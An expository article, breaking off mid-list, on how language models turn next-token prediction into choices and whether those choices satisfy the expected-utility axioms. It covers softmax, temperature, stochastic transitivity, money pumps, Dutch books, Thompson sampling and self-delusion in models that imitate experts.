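# Language models as text predictors, and whether their choices can satisfy the axioms of rational choice

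## How a language model comes to make a choice, and what the axioms demand

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each unit of text that could come next. Its developers first train it to predict the next unit in a very large body of writing, then train it further to work as an assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. People now give these models decisions as well as writing tasks. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) mentions negotiating for a client, assembling the information behind lending decisions, and advising households on saving and investment. Many of these decisions involve a tradeoff, such as between risk and return, where no answer is correct for everyone because the choice depends on preference.

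Economists and philosophers have a standard for such choices, which requires only that they be consistent, whatever the agent wants. An agent that meets the conditions, called the expected utility axioms, behaves as if it assigned a number to every outcome and picked the option with the highest average. Whether a text predictor can meet these conditions depends on how it makes choices.

### From prompt to answer

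One of Buchanan and Foster's prompts offers two portfolios for a year's investment and asks for a reply of A or B only. Option A has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the return varies) of 10%. Option B has an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%. The prompt ends with "I choose Option", and the model has to supply what comes next.

Nearly all current language models process a prompt with a transformer, an architecture that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) proposed for machine translation. Software cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary (about 37,000 entries in the paper's English–German system). For each token, the model looks up a learned list of numbers, called a vector, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position.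 Without the second vector, the later steps would have no access to word order.

The central operation is attention. From each token's vector the model computes three more: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query of one token with the keys of the others to get a score for each pair, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and replaces the token's vector with the weighted sum of the values. In matrix form, with d_k the length of a key vector,

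$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

In a model that generates text, a mask sets the attention scores for all later positions to minus infinity. This makes their weights zero, so each token draws only on itself and the tokens before it. Vaswani and colleagues used six layers, each with eight attention operations in parallel followed by a small network that processes each position separately. After the final layer, the vector at the last word of the prompt can carry information from both portfolios.

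A final linear map converts that last vector into one raw score for each entry in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax then turns them into probabilities:

$$P(i\mid x)=\frac{\exp(u_i(x)/\tau)}{\sum_{j\in V}\exp(u_j(x)/\tau)}$$

Here x is the prompt, u_i(x) is the logit of token i, V is the vocabulary and τ is the temperature, a positive number that the operator sets. Exponentials are always positive, and dividing by their sum makes the results add up to one.

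Suppose the logit for "A" is 2, the logit for "B" is 1, and all other tokens have negligible probability. At temperature 1, the odds of A over B are e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1, so A has a probability of 73%. Halving the temperature raises this to 88%, and doubling it lowers it to 62%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of A approaches 100%. At very high temperatures, every token in the vocabulary becomes about equally likely, including those that make no sense as an answer.

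The decoding rule then picks a token, either by taking the one with the highest score or by drawing at random from the distribution. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) notes that decoding often modifies the softmax distribution before sampling, so the rate at which a deployed model answers A need not equal its softmax probability. The program appends the chosen token to the text and, if the answer needs more tokens, repeats the computation with the longer text. The portfolio question needs only one token, which is the model's choice.

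Nothing in this procedure refers to risk or return, so any leaning towards one portfolio has to come from the prompt and from training, which has two stages. In pretraining, developers run the model over a large corpus and adjust its internal numbers, the parameters, to reduce the cross-entropy, a penalty that is larger when the model gives a lower probability to the token that actually came next. That token serves as the correct answer, so nobody has to label the text. Post-training is all the training that follows. The *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) name instruction tuning, which is further training on requests paired with suitable replies, and reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that receive a reward more likely.

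Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, introduced the now standard term "foundation model" for any model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to a wide range of tasks. They chose the word "foundation" to convey that such a model is incomplete, and they warned that every adapted model inherits the defects of its base. Their leading example was OpenAI's GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters that could do many tasks passably from a description in the prompt, although nobody had explicitly trained it for them. When a model fresh from pretraining chooses between portfolios, it is likewise doing something it was not explicitly trained to do.

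### The expected utility axioms

The theory starts from the relation "at least as good as", which describes how an agent compares options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out four conditions on this relation, following the theory that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944.

*Completeness* requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. A diner who prefers soup to salad or likes them equally satisfies it, but a diner with no view on how they compare does not. How demanding this is depends on what "preference" means. If a preference is just a disposition to choose, completeness holds automatically wherever the agent must choose something. If it is a judgement about which option is better, it is easy to find pairs of options on which an agent has no judgement.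 The encyclopedia's example is whether it is better for two more people to become literate or for two more people to reach the age of sixty.

*Transitivity* requires, for example, that someone who finds tea at least as good as coffee, and coffee at least as good as cocoa, also finds tea at least as good as cocoa.

The other two axioms concern lotteries, meaning options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities. *Continuity* requires that when one option ranks between two others, some lottery over those two is exactly as good as the middle option. A traveller who ranks a holiday in Cardiff above Bangkok, and Bangkok above Amsterdam, might be indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. On a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok is then at 3/4, so the lottery measures how much better one outcome is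 than another. Some people reject continuity because they think no chance of death, however small, is worth taking for ten dollars. The usual reply is that the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

*Independence* requires that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. Suppose a customer prefers tea to coffee, but the café's boiler fails half the time and the waiter then brings water instead. Ordering either drink now gives a half chance of that drink and a half chance of water. The customer should still rank ordering tea at least as high as ordering coffee, because the chance of water is the same for both.

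People often violate this last axiom, and often don't feel that they have made a mistake. In an example that goes back to the French economist Maurice Allais, one ticket is drawn from a hundred. The first choice is between $2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 tickets and nothing on the last one. The second choice is between $2,400 on 34 tickets and $2,500 on 33 tickets, with nothing on the rest. Many people take the certain sum in the first choice and the chance of $2,500 in the second. The two choices differ only in 66 of the tickets, which pay $2,400 under both options in the first choice and nothing under both options in the second. Independence therefore requires someone who prefers the certain $2,400 in the first choice to prefer the chance of $2,400 in the second.

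Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if some function u gives each outcome a number such that the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility,

$$EU(L)=\sum_k p_k\,u(O_k)$$

where p_k is the probability of outcome O_k. The function is unique except for its zero point and its unit, much like a temperature scale. This result explains why Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, use the same four axioms as a test battery for language models: a model that passes has preferences that a utility function can represent.

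*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA) is easily confused with the independence axiom, but it concerns the other options on the menu rather than lotteries. *Scaling preferences using probabilistic choice models* gives the example of a preference for clementine over grapefruit, which must stay the same whether the other options are all citrus fruits or include cheesecake. If a person picks clementine three times as often as grapefruit, the ratio must remain three to one when cheesecake is added, even if cheesecake takes half of all the picks. Violating IIA can be reasonable. For example, adding a tangerine will probably take a larger share of picks from the clementine than from the grapefruit, because tangerines and clementines are so alike.

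### What inconsistency can cost

The traditional defence of transitivity is that an agent who violates it can lose money for certain. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) gives the example of a new professor in 1955 whose dean has three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, contract B an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank means giving up only $500. But the professor prefers C to A, because the $1,000 difference in salary outweighs the difference in rank. Starting with A, the professor pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. The professor now has the original contract and $60 less, and the same trades can be repeated.

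The obvious objection is that a professor who knows the whole series of offers in advance can stop at C and be content. Gustafsson answers with an arrangement in which the payment comes first. The exploiter offers to leave the agent with A for a small fee. If the agent refuses, the exploiter offers B in exchange for A, and if the agent refuses that too, offers C. The agent can predict that it would take C at the last step, so it would take B at the step before, since it prefers B to C. The first offer is therefore a choice between A minus the fee and B. The agent prefers A minus the fee, so it pays, although refusing all three offers would have kept A for free. This works even on an agent with full foresight, provided its preferences stay fixed. Whether the prospect of such losses pushes artificial agents towards consistency is a separate and disputed question.

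Degrees of belief have their own standard of consistency, called coherence. They are coherent if they obey the axioms of probability: no value is negative, a logical truth gets 1, and the probability that either of two incompatible statements is true is the sum of their separate probabilities. The counterpart of the money pump is the Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. *Dutch Book Arguments*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on Bayesian epistemology, describes an agent who believes both a statement and its negation to degree 0.51. If the statement is that it will rain tomorrow, the agent will pay 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and another 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it stays dry. Exactly one ticket pays, so the agent spends $1.02 to receive $1. If both degrees of belief were 0.49, the agent would sell the two tickets to a bookmaker for 98 cents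 and then have to pay out $1.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the general theorem that any violation of the axioms allows a set of bets that guarantees one side a loss. Roughly, the converse also holds, so betting odds that satisfy the axioms allow no such set. The argument has less practical force than it appears to, because an agent whose odds violate the axioms can refuse to bet, and the same odds would guarantee the agent a gain if the bets ran in the other direction. The argument is more useful for showing that the agent has put two different prices on the same thing, a certain dollar.

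### Axioms for an agent that chooses at random

All of this assumes an agent with one fixed answer to each question. At any temperature above zero, a language model can answer A to the portfolio question on one run and B on the next. If every answer counted as a full report of preference, the first reversal would be a violation, even for a model that picks A in 99 runs out of 100. The money pump also no longer guarantees a loss, because an agent that accepts each of the dean's swaps with probability 0.7 completes the circle only about a third of the time.

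Theories of stochastic choice describe an agent by the probability that it picks each option from each menu. *CurmElo* reports that the mathematician H. D. Block and the economist Jacob Marschak defined preference in terms of these probabilities, so that an agent prefers one option to another, or is indifferent between them, if and only if it picks the first at least half the time. Applying a strict version of this definition to the transitivity axiom gives *weak stochastic transitivity*. *Nonhuman Primates Satisfy Utility Maximization in Compliance with the Continuity Axiom* states this condition for repeated choices: if the agent picks A over B more than half the time, and B over C more than half the time, then it picks A over C more than half the time.

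A stricter standard is *strong stochastic transitivity*. *Boundedly rational expected utility theory* defines it as requiring that the probability of picking A over C be at least as large as the greater of two others, the probability of picking A over B and that of picking B over C. If those are 70% and 60%, the weak form requires a probability above 50% for A over C, and the strong form requires at least 70%. People often violate the strong form but rarely the weak form, so a violation of the weak form is more telling.

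The random preference model is another way to combine transitivity with chance. The agent draws a complete ranking at random on each occasion and chooses by it, so every ranking is transitive and only the draw varies. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) compare this model with weak stochastic transitivity in a commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, a paper by Kalenscher and colleagues. An agent can meet one criterion and fail the other. For example, an agent that picks A over B nine times in ten, B over C nine times in ten, and A over C six times in ten satisfies weak stochastic transitivity but doesn't fit the random preference model. If its choices came from randomly drawn rankings, the first two figures would require A to rank above B and B above C in at least eight draws out of ten, and the agent would then pick A over C at least eight times in ten. An agent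 can also draw a transitive ranking every time and still have majority choices that form a cycle.

Buchanan and Foster restate the remaining conditions for a model that answers with one token. They measure completeness as the probability that the answer is on the menu. The softmax gives every token in the vocabulary some probability, so at a positive temperature this measure stays below 100% unless the operator blocks all tokens that are not on the menu. For continuity, they gradually improve an option from clearly worse than a reference option to clearly better, and require that the odds between the two be even at some point. IIA requires that the ratio of the probability of A to the probability of B stay the same when a third option joins the menu. They do not restate the independence axiom, but Block and Marschak's rule extends to it directly. An agent that picks one lottery over another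 more than half the time should not favour the second once the same third lottery is mixed into both.

### Three things a test can measure

A language model's "preferences" and "beliefs" can refer to three different things, and one of these may satisfy an axiom that another violates.

At the most basic level, a language model produces a probability distribution over next tokens. Researchers can compute this distribution from the logits of an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, but with most proprietary models they have to estimate it from repeated answers. Within a single prompt, some of the axioms hold trivially, because the probabilities sum to one by construction and a ranking by logits is always transitive. Buchanan and Foster point out that transitivity can be tested only across prompts, by comparing A with B in one, B with C in another and A with C in a third, because the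 model computes its logits afresh each time.

Temperature and decoding turn the model's distribution into choices, and they can hide a violation or enlarge it. Suppose the odds of A over B are three to one when those are the only options, and three to two when a poor third option is added. The distribution violates IIA, but at a temperature near zero the model answers A both times, so the violation doesn't show up in a test that records only the answers. Temperature can also enlarge a violation. If the model favours A over B, B over C, and C over A, each by 51 to 49, a few dozen sampled answers would look like coin tosses. At a temperature near zero, the model's choices form the same cycle as the professor's preferences, and the dean could collect money from it on every round.

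Finally, a model can state a value or a probability in words. Asked for the chance of rain, it may write "70%". The probability that the model writes this figure might be 90%, but that is not its stated probability of rain. A stated judgement can also differ from a choice. Asked in open text which of two outcomes is better, a model may write that they cannot be compared, which violates completeness understood as judgement, and still pick A every time a prompt forces a choice. Stated probabilities can also be inconsistent with each other, because the softmax places no constraint on the numbers a model writes in separate answers. A model can put the chance of rain at 60% in one conversation and the chance of a dry day at 60% in another, even though each token in both replies came from a valid probability distribution. If the model's figures were used as betting prices, a bookmaker could sell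 it a $1 ticket on each outcome for a total of $1.20 and pay out only $1.

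## What training on next-token prediction rewards in a choice

Any preference a freshly pretrained model shows is a by-product of training it to lower cross-entropy loss, so knowing which predictions lower that loss the most helps explain the preference.

### The prediction with the lowest loss

Let r(x) be the share of training texts that consist of the sequence x, and p(x) the probability that the model gives the same sequence. The loss is the average of −log p(x) over the texts. Gonzàlez i Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, restate a standard result that splits this average in two:

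$$-\sum_x r(x)\log p(x)\;=\;\underbrace{-\sum_x r(x)\log r(x)}_{\text{entropy of the data}}\;+\;\underbrace{\sum_x r(x)\log\frac{r(x)}{p(x)}}_{\text{KL divergence from data to model}}$$

The entropy measures how unpredictable the texts are. It depends only on the data, so training cannot change it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the data. It is zero when the two agree everywhere and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest when the model gives each text a probability equal to its frequency. Since the probability of a text is the product of its next-token probabilities, such a model also matches how often each token follows each passage in the data. Real models only approximate this, because their capacity is limited and most prompts never occurred word for word in training.

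Suppose that 70% of the texts containing the portfolio question continue with A and 30% with B. If the model gives A a probability of p, its average loss on that token is

$$L(p)=-0.7\ln p-0.3\ln(1-p)$$

This curve is lowest at p = 0.7, where the loss is 0.611 nats (the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms), all of it entropy. A model that predicts A with a probability of 0.99 does much worse, with a loss of 1.389 nats. Its loss is almost zero on the texts that continue with A, but 4.6 nats on each of the 30% that continue with B.

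Another way to score the model is to sample an answer from its prediction and check whether it matches the answer in a randomly chosen text. The chance of a match is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), which rises until p reaches 1.

| Probability given to A | Average loss (nats) | Sampled answer agrees with the text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 50% |
| 0.70 | 0.611 | 58% |
| 0.90 | 0.765 | 66% |
| 0.99 | 1.389 | 69.6% |

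A model that always answered A would match the text 70% of the time, while one that sampled A with probability 0.7 would match it 58% of the time. Training that rewarded matches would push the model towards always answering A, but training on cross-entropy pushes it towards giving A a probability of 0.7.

Neither score depends on what the portfolios earn. Even if everyone who bought A lost everything, the best prediction would still be 0.7 as long as 70% of the texts continued with A. The scores don't depend on correctness either, as Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues found when they tested sixteen open-weight models on four sets of reasoning problems. They measured whether a model that becomes more certain of its answer while writing out a solution also gives more probability to the correct answer. This link was unreliable in models that had only been pretrained, and generally stronger in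 models trained further on worked solutions or with rewards. They attribute the difference to the training data, because a collection of correct solutions ties a line of reasoning to the right answer and general text does not.

The loss has no term for the expected utility axioms either. It adds up separate predictions and does not compare answers to different prompts, so it does not penalize a model for reproducing a violation in the data. Suppose that 80% of the people who write about Allais's first choice take the certain $2,400, and 65% of those who write about the second take the chance of $2,500. The loss is lowest when the model predicts those percentages. Block and Marschak's rule says that an agent prefers what it picks more than half the time, so this model prefers the certain $2,400 in the first choice and the chance of $2,500 in the second. Those preferences violate the independence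 axiom, and a model that satisfied the axiom would have a higher loss.

### Matching frequencies or picking the favourite

Probability matching means choosing options in proportion to how often each one occurs. *Explaining Human Choice Probabilities with Simple Vector Representations* (2025) describes a 2009 experiment in which Koehler and James told participants that a computerised urn held 30 green marbles and 10 red ones, then asked them to guess colours. Most participants matched. Guessing green three quarters of the time is right in 62.5% of cases, while always guessing green is right in 75%. Matching still shows that the participants had learned the proportions.

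When sampled at temperature 1, a model at the minimum of the loss is a probability matcher too. At a temperature near zero, the same model always gives the most frequent answer. So the difference between 58% and 70% agreement in the portfolio example depends on a setting the operator picks after training.

Matching doesn't in itself violate the axioms for stochastic choice, since picking A 70% of the time counts as a preference for A. It is harder to reconcile with the original theory. An agent that maximises expected utility and ranks A above B has no reason to pick B, and would mix the two only if it were indifferent.

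Deployed models can err in the opposite direction. *Failure to Mix* (2025) reports a test in which the prompt asked models to give one of two answers with a stated probability. Every model consistently gave the answer with the higher target probability, even when the two targets were nearly equal. Near 50%, moving the target by one percentage point affected a model's answers more than any bias it had towards one of them.

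This is consistent with the mathematics, which concerns how often an answer follows a passage in the training data, since ordinary text contains few requests to answer A with a probability of 0.51. But it means a user who wants an even mix cannot get one just by asking for it. Being predictable can hurt the model. In one of the prompts in *Failure to Mix*, an established company will try to match the model's choice to drive it out of business, so the model loses if the company can predict that choice.

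### Predicting the best action

The texts discussed so far record only what people happened to pick. Records of an expert who knew which action was best are more useful. In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) analysed what a model learns from predicting such an expert.

Let θ stand for a fact that the expert can see and the model cannot, such as which of several slot machines pays best. Let h be the history of plays and outcomes so far. The prediction with the lowest loss is

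$$P(a\mid h)=\sum_\theta P(\theta\mid h)\,P(a\mid\theta)$$

This is an average of what the expert would do in each possible situation, weighted by that situation's probability given the history. If the expert always takes the single best action, P(a | θ) is 1 for that action and 0 for all others. The sum then equals the probability, given the history, that action a is the best one. A model that samples from this prediction picks each action with the probability that that action is best, a procedure called Thompson sampling (proposed in 1933) or posterior sampling.

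In a simple example, machine A is known to pay out a dollar on 60% of plays. Machine B has a 30% chance of being good, in which case it pays out a dollar on 90% of plays. Otherwise it is bad and pays out on 30%. An expert who can see which kind B is plays it only when it is good, which is 30% of the time. A predictor that can't see this therefore does best by giving B a probability of 0.3.

For a single play, sampling from this prediction is a mistake. A player who always picks A wins 60% of the time. B pays out on only 48% of plays on average (0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 30%), so a player who samples wins 56.4% of the time. Over many plays, sampling does better. The player who always picks A learns nothing about B and stays at 60%, while the player who samples tries B now and then, and each result changes the probability that B is good. In the long run this player settles on B if B is good and on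 A if B is bad, and wins 69% of the time.

Ortega and colleagues make the general point that a Thompson sampler is optimal at predicting the expert but not at collecting reward. An agent that maximised expected reward would take into account how many plays remain, so it would try B early and stop trying it when too few plays were left to benefit from the information. The sampler doesn't make this calculation. If B still has a 30% chance of being best on the last play, the sampler picks B 30% of the time.

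The loss from sampling is nevertheless limited. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, bound its regret, which is the expected shortfall compared with someone who makes the best choice in every round. When each option has d known features, its average reward is a weighted sum of them, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the regret over T rounds is at most

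$$\sqrt{\frac{H(A^*)\,d\,T}{2}}$$

H(A*) is the entropy of the initial probabilities that each option is best. Five unrelated machines, each equally likely to be best, have an entropy of 1.61 nats and count as five features. The bound is then about 63 after 1,000 rounds and 634 after 100,000, so the maximum average loss per round falls from about 6 cents on the dollar to less than 1 cent. Good initial information lowers the entropy and therefore tightens the bound.

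All of this describes an ideal predictor. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a real transformer comes close to it. They generated many problems with five slot machines each. For each problem, they trained their model, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, to predict the machine with the highest average payout from a record of up to 500 plays. They never trained it to explore, and they did not update its parameters during the test. When it sampled its choices and added the outcomes to its prompt, it did about as well as Thompson sampling and another standard exploration algorithm. When it was given a fixed record and took its most probable action instead, it again matched Thompson sampling.

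Lee and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, such a model produces the same distribution of actions as posterior sampling. One assumption is that the model fits its training distribution perfectly. Another, which they call compliance, is that the actions in the record depend only on what the player had observed, not on hidden knowledge of the problem. For problems with several steps, they had to change the training so that the model could condition on the actions it had already taken in the current round.

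The theorem requires the label in the training data to be the best action, so it doesn't carry over directly to language models. Lee and colleagues found that labels from another trained agent worked almost as well, but a web page about investing records what someone did or recommended, and nobody has checked whether it was best. In repeated choices, language models have not behaved much like posterior samplers. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) compared models and people on tasks with 100 rounds each. On average, the models' choices matched a simple strategy based on recent outcomes in 78% to 91% of decisions, a much stronger recency bias than people showed. In most of the tasks, the models picked the better option about as often at the end as at the beginning. A posterior sampler would improve with experience, and it would weight old and new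 outcomes equally if the machines didn't change. The models were from early 2025, so the result may not hold for current ones.

Even a perfect predictor of the best action can choose badly, because the training label doesn't show how much better that action is than the alternatives. Suppose a house has a 1% chance of burning down each year, a fire would cost the owner $200,000, and insurance costs $500 a year. Going without insurance loses $2,000 a year on average, four times the price of the policy. But an adviser who could foresee fires would buy insurance in only one year out of a hundred and save the $500 in the others. A model that learned the exact probabilities of this adviser's choices would recommend against insurance 99% of the time, and lowering the temperature would push that toward 100%.

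Predicting the best action can also produce a cycle. Suppose die A has the numbers 2, 4 and 9, die B has 1, 6 and 8, and die C has 3, 5 and 7. Each number on a die is equally likely and pays that many dollars, so all three dice pay $5 on average. When offered two of the dice, an expert who can see how they landed always takes the higher one. A is higher than B in five of the nine possible combinations, B is higher than C in five of nine, and C is higher than A in five of nine. A model that predicts the expert without seeing the dice therefore picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each with a probability of 5/9. This violates weak stochastic transitivity, and at a temperature near zero the model makes these three choices every time. The expert's ranking is transitive on every throw, so the violation arises only because the model lacks the expert's information.

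### When a model's own choice counts as evidence

The expert's actions are useful to a predictor because they reveal what the expert knew. The model goes wrong when it acts and treats its own actions as evidence too. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this self-delusion and explains it with a game in which one box contains a prize and another contains a frog.

Each arrangement is equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. The model learns from records that list which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not where the prize was before the choice. Every opened box in these records contains the prize, so the model predicts the expert's results perfectly. If the expert opens box 1, the model predicts that the prize is in box 1, and it is.

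Now the model plays the game itself. It has no information about the boxes, so it picks each with a probability of 1/2. Suppose that it picks box 1. The text so far looks just like a record in which the expert opened box 1. If θ is the number of the box with the prize and a is the box opened, conditioning on the choice by Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\theta=1\mid a=1)=\frac{1\times\tfrac12}{1\times\tfrac12+0\times\tfrac12}=1$$

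The model predicts a prize with certainty. It would have done the same after picking box 2, although the true chance is 1/2 either way.

The right calculation treats the choice as an intervention, written do(a). The notation comes from causal inference and marks a value that someone has set from outside, so that it carries no evidence about its usual causes. The choice then leaves the probabilities for the boxes as they were:

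$$P(\theta=1\mid do(a=1))=P(\theta=1)=\tfrac12$$

The probability of finding the prize is therefore also 1/2. The location of the prize determined which box the expert opened in the records, but not which box the model opened in its own play.

The deluded model's probabilities are coherent because they follow by Bayes' rule from a single joint distribution, so no Dutch book can guarantee it a loss. But those probabilities describe somebody else's choices, so the model can still make losing bets. A bookmaker could charge it 99 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the chosen box holds the prize, and would make 49 cents per ticket on average.

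With repeated choices, the mistake can compound. Ortega and colleagues simulated a game with five slot machines, where the best machine pays out on 75% of plays and the others on 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. At first, each machine has a 20% chance of being the best. Suppose the imitating model picks machine 3 and wins nothing. If the model treats its own pick as the expert's, the pick raises the probability that machine 3 is best to 60%, and the loss then lowers it to 33%. That is still higher than the initial 20%, even though the only real evidence was the loss. If the model instead treats its pick as an intervention, the probability falls from 20% to about 8%.

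Ortega and colleagues showed three runs of twenty rounds for each method. When the model conditioned on its own actions, two of the three runs settled mainly on a wrong machine. When it treated them as interventions, all three ended on the best one. Three runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic explains the pattern. When the model conditions on its actions, picking a machine multiplies that machine's odds relative to any other by six, while a failed play divides them only by three.

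A language model can have this problem because each token it generates becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next one. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, give the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell" at random. In the training texts, people who named an author usually knew who it was. Once the model has written "Maxwell", it therefore continues as if the name were known to be correct, and repeats the claim with more confidence than a random guess deserves.

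Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested a similar situation in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked Gemma 3 12B, one of Google's open-weight models, which of two latitudes was right for a city. They then asked it again, either showing its first answer or replacing that answer with "xx". Some versions of the second prompt also contained advice from a fictitious second model. Across all versions, Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. When there was no advice, Gemma never changed a visible answer, and its confidence in that answer was 0.21 too high on average. With the answer hidden, its average confidence was almost exactly right.

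The first answer came from the same model and the same question, so it contained no new information about the city. Self-delusion would produce this rise in confidence, but other causes could too. Kumaran and colleagues describe the effect as a drive to stay consistent with earlier commitments, and the experiment doesn't show which stage of training is responsible. Gemma also doesn't simply favor its own text over everything else. When its first answer was hidden and the advice contradicted it, the model lowered its confidence about 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule required.

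A sentence can have this effect even if the model didn't write it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes an experiment that added one sentence to models' unfinished written reasoning at 240 points. In one version, the sentence claimed, without support, that the model's second most likely action was the correct one. In the prompt, this claim looked like something the model had written itself. It shifted the model's next choice towards that action, and comparisons with neutral and supportive sentences indicated that the shift came mainly from the sentence's meaning. The effect was weaker later in the reasoning.

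For preferences, conditioning on earlier choices can be harmless or even useful. A model that happens to pick the low-risk portfolio will then predict the choices of someone who picks low-risk portfolios, so its later answers in the same conversation should fit the first one better than independent draws would. If nobody's existing tastes are at stake, there is no hidden fact for the model to get wrong. But if it is choosing for a client whose attitude to risk isn't specified, it treats its own random pick as evidence about the client, and the confidence it gains is as unfounded as in the game with the boxes. In a separate conversation, the first pick isn't in the prompt, so the model may just as easily start with the high-risk portfolio.

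### When the problem disappears

Self-delusion requires a hidden fact that influenced the expert's actions. If the prompt reveals where the prize is, the model's choice adds no information, and conditioning and intervening give the same result. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small whenever the prompt leaves little doubt about the hidden fact. A second experiment by Kumaran and colleagues is consistent with this. They asked the model which of two numbers was even, a question that needs no outside information, and then presented a wrong answer as the model's own. The model corrected the wrong answer 74.5% of the time. When they presented its actual answer, which was right, the model changed it only 8.8% of the time.

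The problem also disappears if the people in the data had no more information than the model has. Lee and colleagues' compliance assumption guarantees this for the record of plays by ruling out actions based on hidden knowledge. Conditioning on the action is also correct when the action determines the fact. If a model writes a story in which the hero opens a box, its next sentence can establish that the prize was there.

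More data of the same kind doesn't help, and neither does a larger model. Douglas and colleagues stress that even a perfect predictor has this fault, because the error lies in applying correct predictions about the experts to itself. Ortega and colleagues propose a different kind of training, in which the model acts and the expert then reveals what the best action would have been. The game continues from the model's action, so during training that action carries no information about the hidden fact. The expert must be present throughout, because a fixed collection of text doesn't contain what the expert would have done after the model made a move that differs from the recorded one.

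Another remedy is to train the model on the results of its own actions. Douglas and colleagues tried this with a small transformer and a padlock with fifteen switches. The first ten settings of the code were always the same, the last five varied, and the experts in the training data knew the whole code. The model learned that a player who has set the last switches has opened the lock, so it predicted that its own guesses would succeed too. Further training on its own games, with failures marked as failures, reduced the KL divergence between its predictions and the truth from 1.386 to 0.177. The model opened the lock about as often as before (17.1% of the time, up from 16.3%), so the further training mainly corrected its forecasts.

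The same paper describes a related fault in how a model accounts for its own future choices. In a game with three rounds, the player picks a diamond or a heart each time. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round gives a 50% chance of winning whatever follows, and any other sequence loses. Suppose the training data come from players who pick at random. Only a quarter of those who start with a diamond go on to win, so two thirds of all winners started with a heart. A model that predicts what a winner would do therefore starts with a heart two thirds of the time. This is a mistake, because the model chooses its first move as if its later moves would be random, when it would always complete the three diamonds after starting with one.

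Training the model on its own winning games gradually corrects this. Each round doubles the odds of starting with a diamond. They begin at 1 to 2 and become even, then 2 to 1, then 4 to 1. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating the procedure leads to an optimal strategy in any game of this type, provided that the original players tried every action at least sometimes. Two rounds raised a small model's average score at noughts and crosses from 0.71 to 0.83 when it moved first against a random opponent, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. They left testing on full-scale language models to later work.

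## Why a consistent model of text can state inconsistent probabilities

A language model gives every text a probability, which it builds up one token at a time. For a text of n tokens, the chain rule of probability gives

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

If the vocabulary includes an end-of-text token and the model always eventually produces it, the products of the model's next-token probabilities add up to one over all complete texts. The model is then coherent about text, meaning that no set of bets on which text comes next can guarantee it a loss.

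The chain rule doesn't constrain the probabilities stated in a text, though. "The next words are '70%'" and "it will rain" are different events. A prompt about dry weather has its own distribution over continuations, so the stated chances of rain and dry weather need not add up to 100%.

Suppose a model's most likely continuations are "70%" for the chance of rain and "40%" for the chance of dry weather. At those odds, a ticket that pays $1 if it rains costs 70 cents, and a ticket that pays $1 if it stays dry costs 40 cents. Someone who buys both spends $1.10 and gets $1 back, losing 10 cents whatever the weather.

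### The argument for a guaranteed loss

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that a next-word predictor cannot avoid losses of this kind, however much data and computing power go into it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A language model produces a probability distribution over next words, and its output is either the likeliest word or a random draw from that distribution.
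2. When a prompt asks how likely an event is, the possible continuations are claims about its probability. The model therefore predicts which claim will follow.
3. An ideally rational model is *semantically coherent*, meaning that the probability it gives to a sentence depends on how likely it treats the sentence's content as being. If it gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 after "Is A true?", it gives "no" a probability of 0.4 after "Is A not true?".
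4. The model spreads its probability over several hypotheses about how likely things are, and no hypothesis gets as much as half.
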